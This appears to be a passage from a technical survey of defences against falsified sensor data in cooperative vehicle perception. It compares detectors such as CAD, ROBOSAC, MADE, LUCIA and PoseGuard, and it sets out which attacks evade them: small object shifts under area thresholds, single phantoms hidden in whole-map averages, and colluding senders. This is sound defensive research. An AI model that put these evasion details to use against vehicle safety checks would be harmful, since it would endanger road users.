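Position errors had a smaller effect. The test added random errors of up to 0.2 metres to each vehicle's location and up to 0.2 degrees to its heading, which lowered TPR by 3.1% and raised FPR by 0.2%. At a distance of 50 metres, a heading error of 0.2 degrees moves a point by 17 centimetres. Combined with the location error, this shifts a 5-metre-long car sideways by at most about 0.37 metres, so the strip of false conflict beside it measures less than 2 square metres. If a car's own position were wrong by a full metre, every vehicle on its map would have a 5-square-metre strip of conflict along its side.

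At a threshold of 2.7 square metres, the same tolerance lets an attacker report a 5-metre car about half a metre to one side of its true position without setting off an alarm. In the 2026 retest on shifted objects, CAD caught few falsifications of that size.

Distance matters mainly because of the 50-metre limit, and CAD's detections were steady within that range. Zhang and colleagues also write that more than 80% of the false alarms were 60 metres from any honest vehicle. This is hard to explain, since honest vehicles' maps contain nothing at that distance for a box to contradict. They may have meant missed anomalies, which the same chart plots and which would fit the low TPR on missing objects.

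Adding a second attacker lowered the true positive rate (TPR) by 5% on average. Each additional attacker leaves fewer reliable maps, and together they cover less of the road.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

OPV2V contains only vehicles, so Zhang and colleagues added pedestrians and cyclists to the simulation and retrained the perception models. The published text gives four pairs of rates for these objects under the label "FPR/TPR". Read that way, CAD would have raised false alarms on 78.4% of normal cases when the phantom was a pedestrian, and caught only 14.5% of the anomalies. The label is almost certainly the wrong way round. The same paragraph puts the FPR for pedestrians about 12% above the FPR for vehicles and the FPR for cyclists about 4% above it, which works only if the second number in each pair is the FPR. With the order corrected, the rates are:

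| Object | Phantom: TPR | Phantom: FPR | Missing: TPR | Missing: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 78.4% | 14.5% | 38.2% | 13.9% |
| Cyclist | 81.7% | 6.5% | 29.4% | 6.2% |

CAD has more trouble here because it measures conflicts by area. A pedestrian's box might be 0.6 metres on each side, or 0.36 square metres, so a phantom pedestrian could never reach a threshold of 2.7 square metres. Detecting one requires a much lower threshold, which small errors in the maps will also exceed. At 0.3 square metres, for example, a box around a 5-metre car would trigger a false alarm if it were 6 centimetres too far to one side.

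A car could use a separate threshold for each type of object when it looks for phantoms, since each box has a label. This is harder for missing objects, which have no box, only an unexplained cluster of points. The car would have to guess from the cluster's size whether it is a pedestrian or the corner of a van. The most dangerous case at the junction, a pedestrian in front of the van who is missing from the detected objects, is also one of the cases CAD handles worst.

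### Results on real cars

In the eight scenarios that Zhang and colleagues recorded with real cars at the Mcity test site, CAD had an average TPR of 85.3% and an FPR of 2.6%. This is better than in simulation, and the average includes missing objects. The improvement may be partly because the scenes were simple, with three connected cars and only one or two others, so there were few distant vehicles for the software to miss. The recordings show that the map-making works on real sensor data, but they are weak evidence about busy streets.

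### What a sender gains by faking its map

A vehicle that falsifies its sensor data can falsify its occupancy map too. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their tests that it would, so the rates in the main table already allow for an attacker whose map avoids any conflict with the others. In the junction example, the grey car did this by leaving the phantom's location unknown. This keeps the grey car out of the map comparison, but the phantom still stands on 10 square metres of road that two honest cars marked as free.

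The grey car could instead mark the spot as occupied to support its phantom. Its map then contradicts the honest ones across the whole 10 square metres. When the ego vehicle merges the maps, it drops the oncoming car's 9 square metres of free road because they are disputed, and keeps only the 3 square metres it saw itself. The phantom's overlap with known free road falls from 10 square metres to 3, which is barely enough for an alarm.

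If the van had completely hidden the spot from the ego vehicle, one false map would have cancelled out one honest map. The phantom area would have been zero, and the check on detected objects would have found nothing.

However, CAD raises an alert because the maps conflict over 10 square metres. Where the grey car contradicts the ego vehicle's own map, the ego vehicle can trust its own map, and Zhang and colleagues immediately treat such a sender as the attacker. That may be too hasty, since an honest car with a bad position estimate would also contradict the ego vehicle's map, but it makes contradicting that map risky for an attacker. When only other vehicles' maps conflict, Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which works only if most of the vehicles nearby are honest.

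Because the ego vehicle always keeps its own map, there is a floor under CAD's performance. In the worst case, an attacker disputes everything the other vehicles send, and the ego vehicle is left with what it saw itself. Zhang and colleagues measured TPR under that condition:

| Fusion | False picture | TPR with all maps | TPR with ego map only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Phantom object | 80.9% | 71.7% |
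| Intermediate | Phantom object | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| Late | Phantom object | 84.8% | 78.1% |
| Early | Missing object | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Intermediate | Missing object | 42.5% | 28.7% |

Most of CAD's success against phantoms therefore comes from the ego vehicle's own LiDAR. The other vehicles' maps add 7 to 10 points for phantoms and about 14 for missing objects. This is partly because the target in the tests is always within 30 metres of the ego vehicle and often in plain view. Shared maps should matter more for objects the ego vehicle cannot see, which are the reason vehicles share data.

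Sharing maps can also help an attacker, because a map shows every participant, including a dishonest one, which ground its sender can see. In 2026, Tao and colleagues found that CAD caught fewer than half as many phantoms when the attacker used this information.

### Comparison with CARLO, LIFE and MDS

Zhang and colleagues ran three older detectors on the same attacks. None of them has access to maps from other vehicles.

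CARLO, from 2020, looks for fake objects in a single LiDAR scan. A real car blocks laser pulses, so few should pass through its bounding box and hit something behind the car. CARLO measures how much of the box the pulses seem to have crossed and raises an alarm if the share is too high. It was designed to detect attacks that shine lasers into a car's sensor. In the comparison, the ego vehicle ran CARLO on every point cloud it received.

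LIFE checks whether the LiDAR and a camera detect the same objects. It also checks whether successive camera frames are consistent, but Zhang and colleagues left this check out, arguing that an attacker can keep false data consistent from frame to frame.

Ambrosin and colleagues proposed MDS in 2019 for vehicles that share object lists. It compares the final list of objects with the ego vehicle's own occupancy map, then combines the results from several vehicles by majority vote.

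| Detector | What it compares | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Fused objects with several vehicles' maps | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| CARLO | Each box with the laser pulses that cross it | 77.7% | 3.9% |
| LIFE | LiDAR objects with camera objects | About 80% | 26% |
| MDS | Fused objects with the ego vehicle's map | 9 to 15 points below CAD | Not listed |

The CAD and CARLO figures are for phantoms in early fusion, and the LIFE figures are for early-fusion attacks in general. The MDS range covers all the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

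On these numbers, CARLO is nearly as good as CAD, but it did worse when Zhang and colleagues made the false points more faithful to how a real scanner works. Its TPR fell to 63.8% and its FPR rose to 14.7%, while the attack became only 5.6% less successful. When the false points fully obeyed the physics of laser scanning, CARLO did little better than chance, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time. A check on the physics of one scan fails once the attacker can imitate that physics. CAD checks only whether a detected object stands on road that another vehicle saw as empty, regardless of how the false data was made.

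LIFE catches about as many attacks as CAD, but with an FPR of 26% it would often raise false alarms. It compares the results of separate camera and LiDAR processes, and an error in either can look like an attack. Both processes make more errors on distant objects.

The comparison with MDS is the most informative about CAD's design, because the main difference between the two is that CAD shares maps between vehicles. Zhang and colleagues argue that the majority vote in MDS adds nothing here, since an attacker can send false data to one victim and honest data to the other vehicles, which then vote that nothing is wrong. This leaves MDS with only the ego vehicle's own map, and its rates are about as far below CAD's as those in the ego-only test. An honest vehicle's map remains useful because it records what that vehicle saw on the road, whatever the attacker sent it.

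The team that designed CAD produced all of these results, chose the attacks and rebuilt LIFE with its own components. CARLO and LIFE were also designed for other conditions, so the comparison shows only that they transfer poorly to cooperative perception. Zhang and colleagues point out that a car can run several of these detectors together. CARLO might be the most useful addition because it needs only the sender's own points, so it could catch a carelessly made phantom in a place that no honest vehicle can see.

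## Finding the dishonest sender by comparing detections or neural features

CAD checks locations on the road and needs every vehicle to draw and send an extra map. It can also flag a phantom without identifying the vehicle that sent it. Other detectors check the collaborators themselves, usually using the feature maps that vehicles already exchange for intermediate fusion. The ego vehicle looks for a collaborator whose data does not fit, then excludes it from the fusion or gives its data less weight.

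Most of these detectors reduce a whole scene to one or two scores per collaborator. As a result, they are good at catching attacks that corrupt the whole scene, but in tests from 2026 they were poor at catching a single phantom or missing car.

### Random groups that must agree with the ego vehicle

*Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) proposes ROBOSAC, which adapts RANSAC, the algorithm CAD uses to find the ground. The ego vehicle first detects objects using only its own sensor data. It then picks some collaborators at random, fuses their feature maps with its own and runs the detector again. If the two sets of boxes are similar enough, it uses the fused result. Otherwise it draws another random group. If it runs out of draws, it uses its original detections.

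The number of draws depends on the share of dishonest collaborators, η, and the number of collaborators in each group, s. A random group is entirely honest with probability (1 − η)^s, so the chance p of drawing at least one honest group in N draws is:

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N

Solving for N gives the number of draws needed, rounded up:

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − η)^s)

Suppose 20% of collaborators are dishonest and the ego vehicle wants five honest ones. A random group of five is entirely honest with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so each draw has a 67% chance of including a dishonest collaborator. The chance that every draw fails is 1.3% after 11 draws and 0.9% after 12, so the ego vehicle must allow for 12 draws to be 99% sure of finding an honest group.

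The formula treats every pick as independent, which is more accurate for a large number of vehicles than for the few around one car. Suppose the ego vehicle has five collaborators, one of them dishonest, and draws groups of four to find the honest ones. The formula gives a 41% chance of success per draw and a limit of 9 draws. But only one of the five possible groups leaves out the dishonest vehicle, so the real chance is 20%, and the ego vehicle needs 21 draws to be 99% sure of finding that group.

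The formula also requires the ego vehicle to know η. When it does not, Li and colleagues have it start by trusting everyone and then try smaller groups. If a group of s out of S collaborators agrees with the ego vehicle, at least s/S of them are honest. Larger groups might have failed earlier by chance, so the ego vehicle retries them up to the limit from the formula. With five collaborators, the limit for groups of four is the 9 draws above, which would miss the one honest group 13% of the time, not the 1% the formula is meant to give.

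Deciding what counts as agreement is harder. Honest collaborators should add objects that the ego vehicle cannot see, since that is the purpose of sharing. The tolerance has to allow for these additions, but a phantom also appears as one extra box. Shifting a car by half a metre changes overall agreement even less.

### Halving the group

CP-Guard, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2024, works even when the share of attackers is unknown. The ego vehicle splits its collaborators into two halves and tests each half against its own view. It accepts everyone in a half that passes. If a half fails, it keeps splitting and testing that half until it has isolated the dishonest vehicles or has enough honest ones. Laboratories use the same method, called group testing, when they pool blood samples and retest only the pools that come back positive.

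With one attacker among five collaborators, the first split gives groups of two and three. The ego vehicle needs four checks in total if the attacker is in the pair, and four or six, depending on the next split, if the attacker is in the group of three. The calculated average is 4.8 checks, and Hu and colleagues measured 4.79.

Checking five collaborators one at a time takes five checks, so repeatedly halving the group to find an attacker saves almost none. With four attackers among the five, halving takes eight checks. It is more useful in large groups, where it could find one attacker among 100 collaborators in about 14 checks.

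Hu and colleagues tested CP-Guard on a task most papers don't use, labeling each patch of a top-down map as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. They scored it by mean IoU across the classes. On the simulated V2X-Sim data, the score was 40.5 with honest collaborators and 37.1 with the ego vehicle alone. The strongest attack lowered it to 14.3, and CP-Guard brought it back to 39.3. Ignoring every collaborator would also have recovered most of the loss.

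CP-Guard reports no true or false positive rates, but its threshold tests show the trade-off indirectly. The method rejects a group when the similarity between the two maps falls below 0.08, a threshold chosen because it worked best in these same tests. At 0.02, it let attackers through, and the score fell to 26.0. At 0.15, it began to reject honest vehicles, and the score fell to 37.5, close to what the ego vehicle achieves alone.

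### Using the previous frame as the reference

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard assume that the ego vehicle's own view is reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* drops that assumption, since someone could be attacking the ego vehicle's LiDAR directly. Its method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), compares the current frame with the previous one. Traffic changes little in the 100 milliseconds between frames, so their lists of detected objects should mostly match.

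PRBI compares the detected boxes in two frames using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched boxes divided by the number of distinct boxes across both frames. In the paper's tests on V2X-Sim, the similarity was around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack. PRBI treats a frame as suspicious when the similarity falls below 0.35.

It then splits the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group separately and compares both results with the last good frame. Vehicles in a group that passes get a mark in their favour. In the next frame, PRBI puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. Over several frames, the marks show how many attackers there are. A randomly chosen group contains none of k attackers with a probability of about 1 in 2^k, so:

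estimated number of attackers = log₂(all marks that vehicles could have earned / marks that they did earn)

Five vehicles checked over eight frames could earn 40 marks. If they earn 10, the estimated number of attackers is log₂(40/10), or two. PRBI uses Bayes' theorem and each vehicle's record to calculate the probability that the vehicle is honest, and the two vehicles with the lowest probabilities become the suspects. PRBI uses a statistical test to determine when the estimate has settled. Until then, the ego vehicle fuses data only from vehicles that have earned at least one mark.

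The cost is about 2.5 checks per frame on average. The table gives the average number of checks, with the maximum in brackets, for a group of five:

| Dishonest share | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | PRBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 (19) | 4.8 (6) | 2.0 (2) |
| 40% | 10.4 (39) | 6.6 (8) | 2.4 (4) |
| 60% | 8.3 (46) | 7.6 (8) | 2.6 (6) |
| 80% | 4.7 (17) | 8.0 (8) | 2.9 (8) |

The ROBOSAC and CP-Guard columns are identical to those Hu and colleagues published for CP-Guard, so they probably come from the same measurements. ROBOSAC's averages are close to the 5, 10, 10 and 5 draws predicted by counting the possible groups, which supports the correction to its formula for small groups.

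PRBI needs less computation per frame because it spreads its work over several frames. With five vehicles, it converged in two to four frames in most tests. It found every attacker and wrongly identified honest vehicles only when 40% of the group were dishonest, at rates of 4% to 11% depending on the settings. Larger groups take much longer. At ten frames a second, 15 vehicles needed about 100 frames (10 seconds) and 20 vehicles needed up to 500 (50 seconds).

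Instead of relying on a trusted vehicle, the method assumes that the first frame is correct and that an attack changes a large part of the picture. If an attack were already under way when the ego vehicle joined the group, the attacked frame would become the reference. In a scene with 20 cars that otherwise match perfectly from frame to frame, adding one phantom lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.95. To push it below 0.35, an attacker would have to add 38 phantoms or remove 14 of the 20 cars.

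*All Vehicles Can Lie* argues that missing a mild attack is tolerable because such an attack does little harm to perception. That is true if harm is measured by AP, but a single phantom object directly ahead can still make a car brake. The paper tested only destructive attacks, which cut AP from about 80 to between 5 and 34.

### Turning disagreement into a p-value

A threshold of 0.08 or 0.35 does not indicate how often a detector will flag an honest vehicle. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tries to set that rate in advance. It tests each collaborator separately by fusing its feature map with the ego vehicle's and measuring what changes, using two statistics.

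The first, match loss, compares the boxes the ego vehicle detects alone with those it detects together with the collaborator. An algorithm pairs up the boxes in the two lists, and each pair contributes:

loss = max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − IoU)

Here p is the detector's confidence in the box before fusion and p′ its confidence afterwards. Suppose the ego vehicle detects a van with a confidence of 0.9, and fusion lowers this to 0.3 and shifts the box so that the IoU is 0.5. The van's loss is 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. MADE then averages the loss over all the boxes of that type. If the ego vehicle also sees three cars with a loss of 0.1 each, the average is 0.35, but with 19 such cars it is only 0.15. Because the formula measures damage to what the ego vehicle already sees, the loss rises little when honest collaborators add new objects or when an attacker adds a phantom in a place the ego vehicle cannot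 see.

The second statistic, collaborative reconstruction loss, uses the features. MADE subtracts the ego vehicle's feature map from the fused one, leaving only what the collaborator changed. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, is trained on the changes that honest collaborators make. It reconstructs unfamiliar changes badly, so a large error is suspicious.

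To convert a score into a p-value, MADE compares it with scores from clean data:

p-value = (1 + number of clean cases with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of clean cases)

If 9 of 999 clean cases score at least as high as the collaborator, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. For an honest collaborator, a p-value that low should occur in about 1 in 100 tests.

MADE runs two tests on each collaborator, so an honest one has two chances to fail by accident. MADE corrects for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With a target of 5%, it flags a collaborator if the smaller p-value is at most 0.025 or if both are at most 0.05. For example, it would flag a collaborator with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, but not one with 0.03 and 0.20.

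The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings. Every finding against an honest collaborator is false, so the chance of flagging that collaborator in one frame is at most 5%, provided the two p-values are independent or tend to rise and fall together. This limit does not apply to a whole group of collaborators or a whole drive. With four honest collaborators and independent errors, the chance of flagging at least one in a given frame can reach 19%.

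The limit also depends on new scenes resembling the clean data. Zhao and colleagues put this to the test by calibrating MADE on V2X-Sim scenes with two or three vehicles and testing it on three scenes with four. These are the rates they measured:

| Attack strength | MADE: TPR | MADE: FPR | Match loss only: TPR | Match loss only: FPR | Reconstruction loss only: TPR | Reconstruction loss only: FPR |
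|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 59.3% | 7.6% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Medium | 95.8% | 6.9% | 96.3% | 13.8% | 73.3% | 1.8% |
| Strong | 94.7% | 5.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% | 82.5% | 1.5% |

MADE's false positive rate is close to the 5% target partly by luck, because two calibration errors largely cancelled out. Match loss alone gave two to three times the intended rate, and reconstruction loss alone gave less than half of it. Attack strength should not affect the false positive rate, because MADE tests each honest vehicle without the attacker's data, so the differences between rows roughly show how noisy these numbers are.

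On DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings with one vehicle and one roadside unit per scene, Zhao and colleagues report only AP, not a false alarm rate. The vehicle alone scored 59.4, and adding honest data from the roadside unit raised this to 65.0. With MADE running and no attack, AP was 60.6, so about four-fifths of the gain from cooperation was lost. MADE must have been rejecting the honest unit much of the time, which suggests a false positive rate far above 5%. Under attack, AP with MADE was about 59, roughly the same as for the vehicle alone.

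On these recordings, ROBOSAC kept all the benefit of shared perception when there was no attack, but under attack it scored 42 to 48, well below the vehicle's score on its own.

### Training a classifier on known attacks

All the checks so far except MADE's reconstruction loss rerun the object detector on each candidate group. CP-Guard+ (Hu et al., 2025) works directly on the feature maps. It subtracts each collaborator's map from the ego vehicle's and passes the difference to a neural network that classifies the sender as honest or malicious. Subtraction removes most of the background that both vehicles see. When the network received the two maps side by side instead, TPR fell from 97% to 62%.

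The network was trained on examples of five attacks. Its training objective also includes a term that pulls honest examples into a tight cluster and pushes malicious ones away from it, to help the network recognise new attacks.

Their tests used different limits on how much an attacker could change each feature value. At a limit of 0.25, CP-Guard+ caught 97.4% of malicious maps on average, with an FPR of 0.09%. The weak attacks were harder at a limit of 0.10:

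| Attack | TPR | TPR when the attack was not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| C&W | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 56.8% | 28.6% |
| Random noise | 55.6% | 59.0% |

The first three attacks are strong and the last two are weak. The false positive rate (FPR) stayed below 1% throughout. An FPR of 0.09% is about one false alarm in 1,100 honest maps, so the small differences between these FPRs come from one or two cases.

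These are the lowest false alarm rates in this group of detectors, but they come from favourable conditions. The honest maps used for training and testing came from the same simulated dataset, and all five attacks degrade the whole scene. Hu and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the classifier and try to evade it. They also warn that complex traffic could cause more false alarms.

CP-Guard+ is also fast. On a server with professional graphics cards, Hu and colleagues measured a median of 70 frames a second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC. A LiDAR produces ten frames a second, so even ROBOSAC keeps up on a typical frame. But ROBOSAC's workload varies from frame to frame, and a frame that needs 40 draws could easily take longer than 100 milliseconds. MADE's workload is more predictable and grows with the number of collaborators.

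### Weighting data by trust, and the trouble with single objects

Chenyi Wang and colleagues presented LUCIA at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It shrinks and normalises each vehicle's feature map, measures how far the map is from the other vehicles' maps, and assigns low trust when the distance is large. The fusion network then gives less weight to data from less trusted vehicles, rather than rejecting any vehicle outright. The method needs no extra runs of the object detector.

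LUCIA works well when one attacker degrades detection across the whole scene. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested it on the simulated OPV2V data. One attacker lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.91 to 0.37. LUCIA restored it to 0.85, compared with 0.49 for ROBOSAC. These results cover only AP, not false alarm rates.

The results are very different when the attacker falsifies one object. In their October 2026 tests of SABER, Liu and colleagues also ran ROBOSAC and LUCIA against single phantoms and single missing objects:

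| False picture | Traces in the feature map | ROBOSAC: TPR | ROBOSAC: FPR | LUCIA: TPR | LUCIA: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missing object | Around the target | 3.9% | 3.5% | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| One missing object | Across the whole map | 4.8% | 3.7% | 90.9% | 3.3% |
| One phantom object | Around the target | 1.9% | 1.9% | 27.1% | 27.4% |

ROBOSAC was about as likely to reject an honest vehicle as the attacker, so it did no better than chance. LUCIA also did no better than chance when the traces were local, with an AUC of 0.52 for missing objects and 0.49 for phantoms, so no choice of threshold would have helped. The attacks with local traces removed the target from the attacker's own output in every eligible case and inserted a phantom in 81%, so failed attacks did not cause the low detection rates. Falsifying three objects instead of one changed the results very little.

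ROBOSAC and LUCIA can both miss a change to a single car because they compare the whole scene. ROBOSAC compares full lists of boxes, so one wrong box among many leaves the agreement above its limit, and a stricter limit would reject more honest vehicles. LUCIA averages over the whole feature map, and a car occupies only about a thousandth of a map covering 100 by 100 metres. Honest vehicles see the road from different places, so their maps can easily differ by more than that.

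LUCIA succeeded only against SOMBRA, an attack that changes features across the whole map and comes from the same 2025 paper as LUCIA. The poor results are unlikely to be due to a careless setup, since Wang also co-wrote the SABER study.

The averaging is hard to fix by tuning. In their May 2026 study of trust poisoning, Liu and colleagues found that shrinking the maps more makes LUCIA less likely to blame the wrong vehicle, but only by discarding the evidence it relies on. They also found that the distance between feature maps does not track which objects a vehicle can physically see, so an honest vehicle with an unusual viewpoint can look like an attacker. In the SABER tests, LUCIA distrusted 25% to 27% of vehicles before the attacks began.

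### When several senders lie together

Measuring each vehicle against the group works only while the group is mostly honest. Take five vehicles, including the ego vehicle, and suppose that two honest maps are 0.2 apart, an honest and a dishonest map are 1.0 apart, and two dishonest maps are 0.1 apart. A simple rule gives each vehicle a trust of 1 − d/d_max, where d is its average distance from the other four and d_max is the largest such average. The trust values change as follows:

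| Dishonest vehicles | Honest: average distance | Dishonest: average distance | Honest: trust | Dishonest: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.31 |

With two dishonest vehicles, the gap in trust is already much smaller. Three form a false majority, so the rule assigns high trust to the attackers and low trust to the honest vehicles.

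He and colleagues observed this with LUCIA on OPV2V. With two attackers, its average trust was 0.68 for honest vehicles and 0.62 for attackers, which is almost no separation. The attackers in these tests did not coordinate, so even senders who act independently can end up looking alike. The AP figures, at an IoU of 0.5, show how quickly the defence failed:

| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
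|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

ROBOSAC held up much better because it compares every group with the ego vehicle's own view, which other vehicles cannot outvote. Its poor result with a single attacker is odd. Perhaps a lone attacker did less damage, so some spoiled groups were still close enough to the ego vehicle's view to pass.

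GLST, the method that He and colleagues propose, combines three trust signals so that fooling one of them is not enough:

- **Global:** the distance rule from the example, with a weight of 0.3. The ego vehicle always gets the smallest distance in the group, so a false majority cannot make it distrust itself.
- **Local:** a comparison at three levels of detail, with a weight of 0.5. It covers only places where the ego vehicle's features are strong but its detections are uncertain. The reference is the ego vehicle's own map when there are three vehicles or fewer, and otherwise an average of all the maps weighted by the global signal.
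- **Structural:** the similarity between a collaborator's pattern of features and the ego vehicle's in those same places, with a weight of 0.2.

GLST adds the three weighted signals and uses the total to scale each vehicle's influence on the fused picture. With two attackers, it gave honest vehicles an average trust of 0.32 and attackers 0.02. Much of the protection probably comes from the ego vehicle's own view, as it does for ROBOSAC. In groups of more than three vehicles, the local signal still depends on the global one, which a false majority can mislead.

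In the tests, removing the local signal caused the largest loss of accuracy on the strictest measure when there were two attackers. But the check covers only places where the ego vehicle's own features are strong, so it probably helps little with a spot behind a van, where the ego vehicle has almost no data.

Against PGD, one of the strong attacks that spoil the whole scene, ROBOSAC nearly matched GLST, and both scored 0.68 AP with four attackers. ROBOSAC, published in 2023, therefore remains competitive on AP against destructive attacks. He et al. call GLST lightweight but give no running times. They also report no TPR or FPR, and no AP on scenes without an attack, so GLST's effect on honest vehicles is unknown.

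Detectors that compare each collaborator with the ego vehicle face a different form of collusion. MADE tests senders one at a time, so coordinated attackers can divide the damage until none looks suspicious alone. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three attackers against one ego vehicle. AP was 49.6 when the ego vehicle knew whom to exclude. MADE reached 48.5 against independent attackers and 44.0 against coordinated ones. Against the coordinated attackers, match loss alone reached 45.5 and reconstruction loss alone reached 27.5.

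PRBI handled four attackers out of five in its tests because it compares groups with an earlier frame rather than with each other. Colluding senders could still evade it by being present in the first frame or by changing too little to trigger it.

Other detectors, including MATE, GCP and STTrust, collect evidence on each collaborator over many frames. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) introduced STTrust in November and compared it with ROBOSAC and GLST on three datasets. STTrust recovered more AP than either of them against attacks that imitate honest data.

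## Small shifts of real objects, and checks around each object

Unlike adding a phantom car or removing a real one, shifting a car does not change the number of objects in the fused picture. Honest vehicles also see the car, but its box in the fused picture is half a metre from where it should be, as with the taxi at the junction.

Small shifts of real objects evade detectors for two reasons. The false box mostly overlaps the real one, so comparing boxes or areas reveals little conflict. The shift also changes only a tiny part of a feature map, so comparing whole maps barely reveals it. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested five existing detectors on shifted objects and proposed PoseGuard, a new detector that examines each object separately.

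### How much road a shifted box covers

Take a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, whose box covers 8 square metres. If the fused picture moves the box sideways by d metres without turning it, then for shifts of up to 2 metres:

overlap = 4 × (2 − d)

IoU = overlap / (16 − overlap)

falsely covered road = 8 − overlap = 4d

A shift along the car's length covers only 2d square metres of new road, because the box is narrower in that direction.

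| False picture | IoU with the real box | Falsely covered road |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom car on an empty spot | 0 | 8.0 m² |
| Real car moved 0.5 m lengthwise | 0.78 | 1.0 m² |
| Real car moved 0.5 m sideways | 0.60 | 2.0 m² |
| Real car moved 1 m lengthwise | 0.60 | 2.0 m² |
| Real car moved 1 m sideways | 0.33 | 4.0 m² |

CAD's threshold is about 2.7 square metres. The phantom covers almost three times that area, but a half-metre shift in either direction stays below the threshold. By this arithmetic, CAD would not flag sideways shifts of up to 0.68 metres or lengthwise shifts of up to 1.35 metres.

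Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 1-metre shift, which they say leaves the conflict below the threshold. That is true of a lengthwise shift but not of one straight to the side. They also give the threshold as about 2.7 square metres in the main text but 1.7 in the appendix. At 1.7, CAD could barely detect a half-metre sideways shift, and only if the whole strip of falsely covered road was visible.

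A shifted box often does not overlap road known to be free, because a car hides the road behind it. A box moved towards the observing vehicle covers road that vehicle has seen to be free, but a box moved away covers road hidden behind the car, which the map marks as unknown. In the second case, CAD has to rely on its check for missing objects, since the near side of the real car sticks out of the box. If the scanner has hit only the near side and one end, the occupied region is a triangle of 4 square metres, of which 1.75 lie outside the box.

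Detectors that compare lists of boxes can miss small shifts. ROBOSAC and MATE, for example, treat two boxes that overlap enough as the same object, so they miss a half-metre shift. SABER would probably miss it too. It keeps separate evidence about each object so that correct reports on other cars cannot outweigh a false one, but that evidence records only whether a sender reported a box matching the object, and a slightly shifted box still matches. Liu and colleagues tested SABER on phantom and missing objects, not shifts.

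### Why whole-map comparisons miss the shift

The feature map in the 2026 tests was a grid of 704 by 200 cells (140,800 in all), each 0.4 metres on a side. Zhang and colleagues write in one passage that a shift changes about 50 cells (0.04% of the map) and in another that it changes about 400 (0.3%). Both figures are plausible, since a car of 8 square metres covers 50 cells and an 8-by-8-metre patch around it covers 400.

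Suppose two honest vehicles' maps differ by 1 unit per cell on average, and the shift raises the difference to 10 units in 400 cells. The average over the whole map becomes:

(140,400 × 1 + 400 × 10) / 140,800 = 1.026

A tenfold difference in the 400 cells around the taxi raises the average over all cells by 2.6%. If only 50 cells change, the average rises by 0.3%. Ordinary differences in what two cars can see would easily hide either rise. The average difference over just the 400 cells around the taxi is the full 10 units.

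Zhang and colleagues found that the average trust score that LUCIA gave the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to affect the fusion. When they compared only the area around the object, the signal was three to nine times as strong as the background.

LUCIA shrinks the maps, which makes small shifts even harder to detect. In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) did this partly so that small position errors would not count against honest vehicles, but a false shift of half a metre is about the same size as those errors.

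In their trust-poisoning study, Liu and colleagues removed a whole object from one vehicle's LiDAR data by replacing the object's points with ground. The level of suspicion LUCIA assigned to that vehicle rose only moderately above normal, and shifting an object by half a metre changes the data less than removing it. The study is not fully independent evidence, since Qingzhao Zhang co-wrote both it and the papers on CAD and PoseGuard.

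### Existing detectors at a 5% false positive rate

Zhang and colleagues ran single-frame and multi-frame tests. In the single-frame tests, the attack moved a car by 0.5 to 2 metres in a random direction and turned it by up to 10 degrees. The cars were 3.5 to 38 metres away, with equal numbers of easy, moderate and hard targets in the simulated data. In the multi-frame tests, the attack lasted three frames and never placed the car more than 0.5 metres from its true position. These cars were much closer, averaging 4.8 metres away in the simulated scenes.

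The tests used three fusion models on the simulated OPV2V data and one on the real V2X-Real recordings. At the fixed FPR of 5%, random alarms would give a TPR of 5%. The table shows the TPR for each setting, with a range where the rate varied with the way the attack was planned:

| Fusion model and data | Test | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | Single frame | 50.3% | 7.7% | 8.3% | 96.0% |
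| V2VNet, OPV2V | Single frame | 46.7% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | Single frame | 72.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 98.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | Single frame | 21.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 80.5% |
| AttFusion, OPV2V | Multi-frame | 11–13% | 5% | 7% | 80–84% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | Multi-frame | 6–8% | 8–9% | 7% | 58–59% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | Multi-frame | 5–6% | 5% | 7–8% | 76–77% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | Multi-frame | 6–7% | 4% | 6% | 49–53% |

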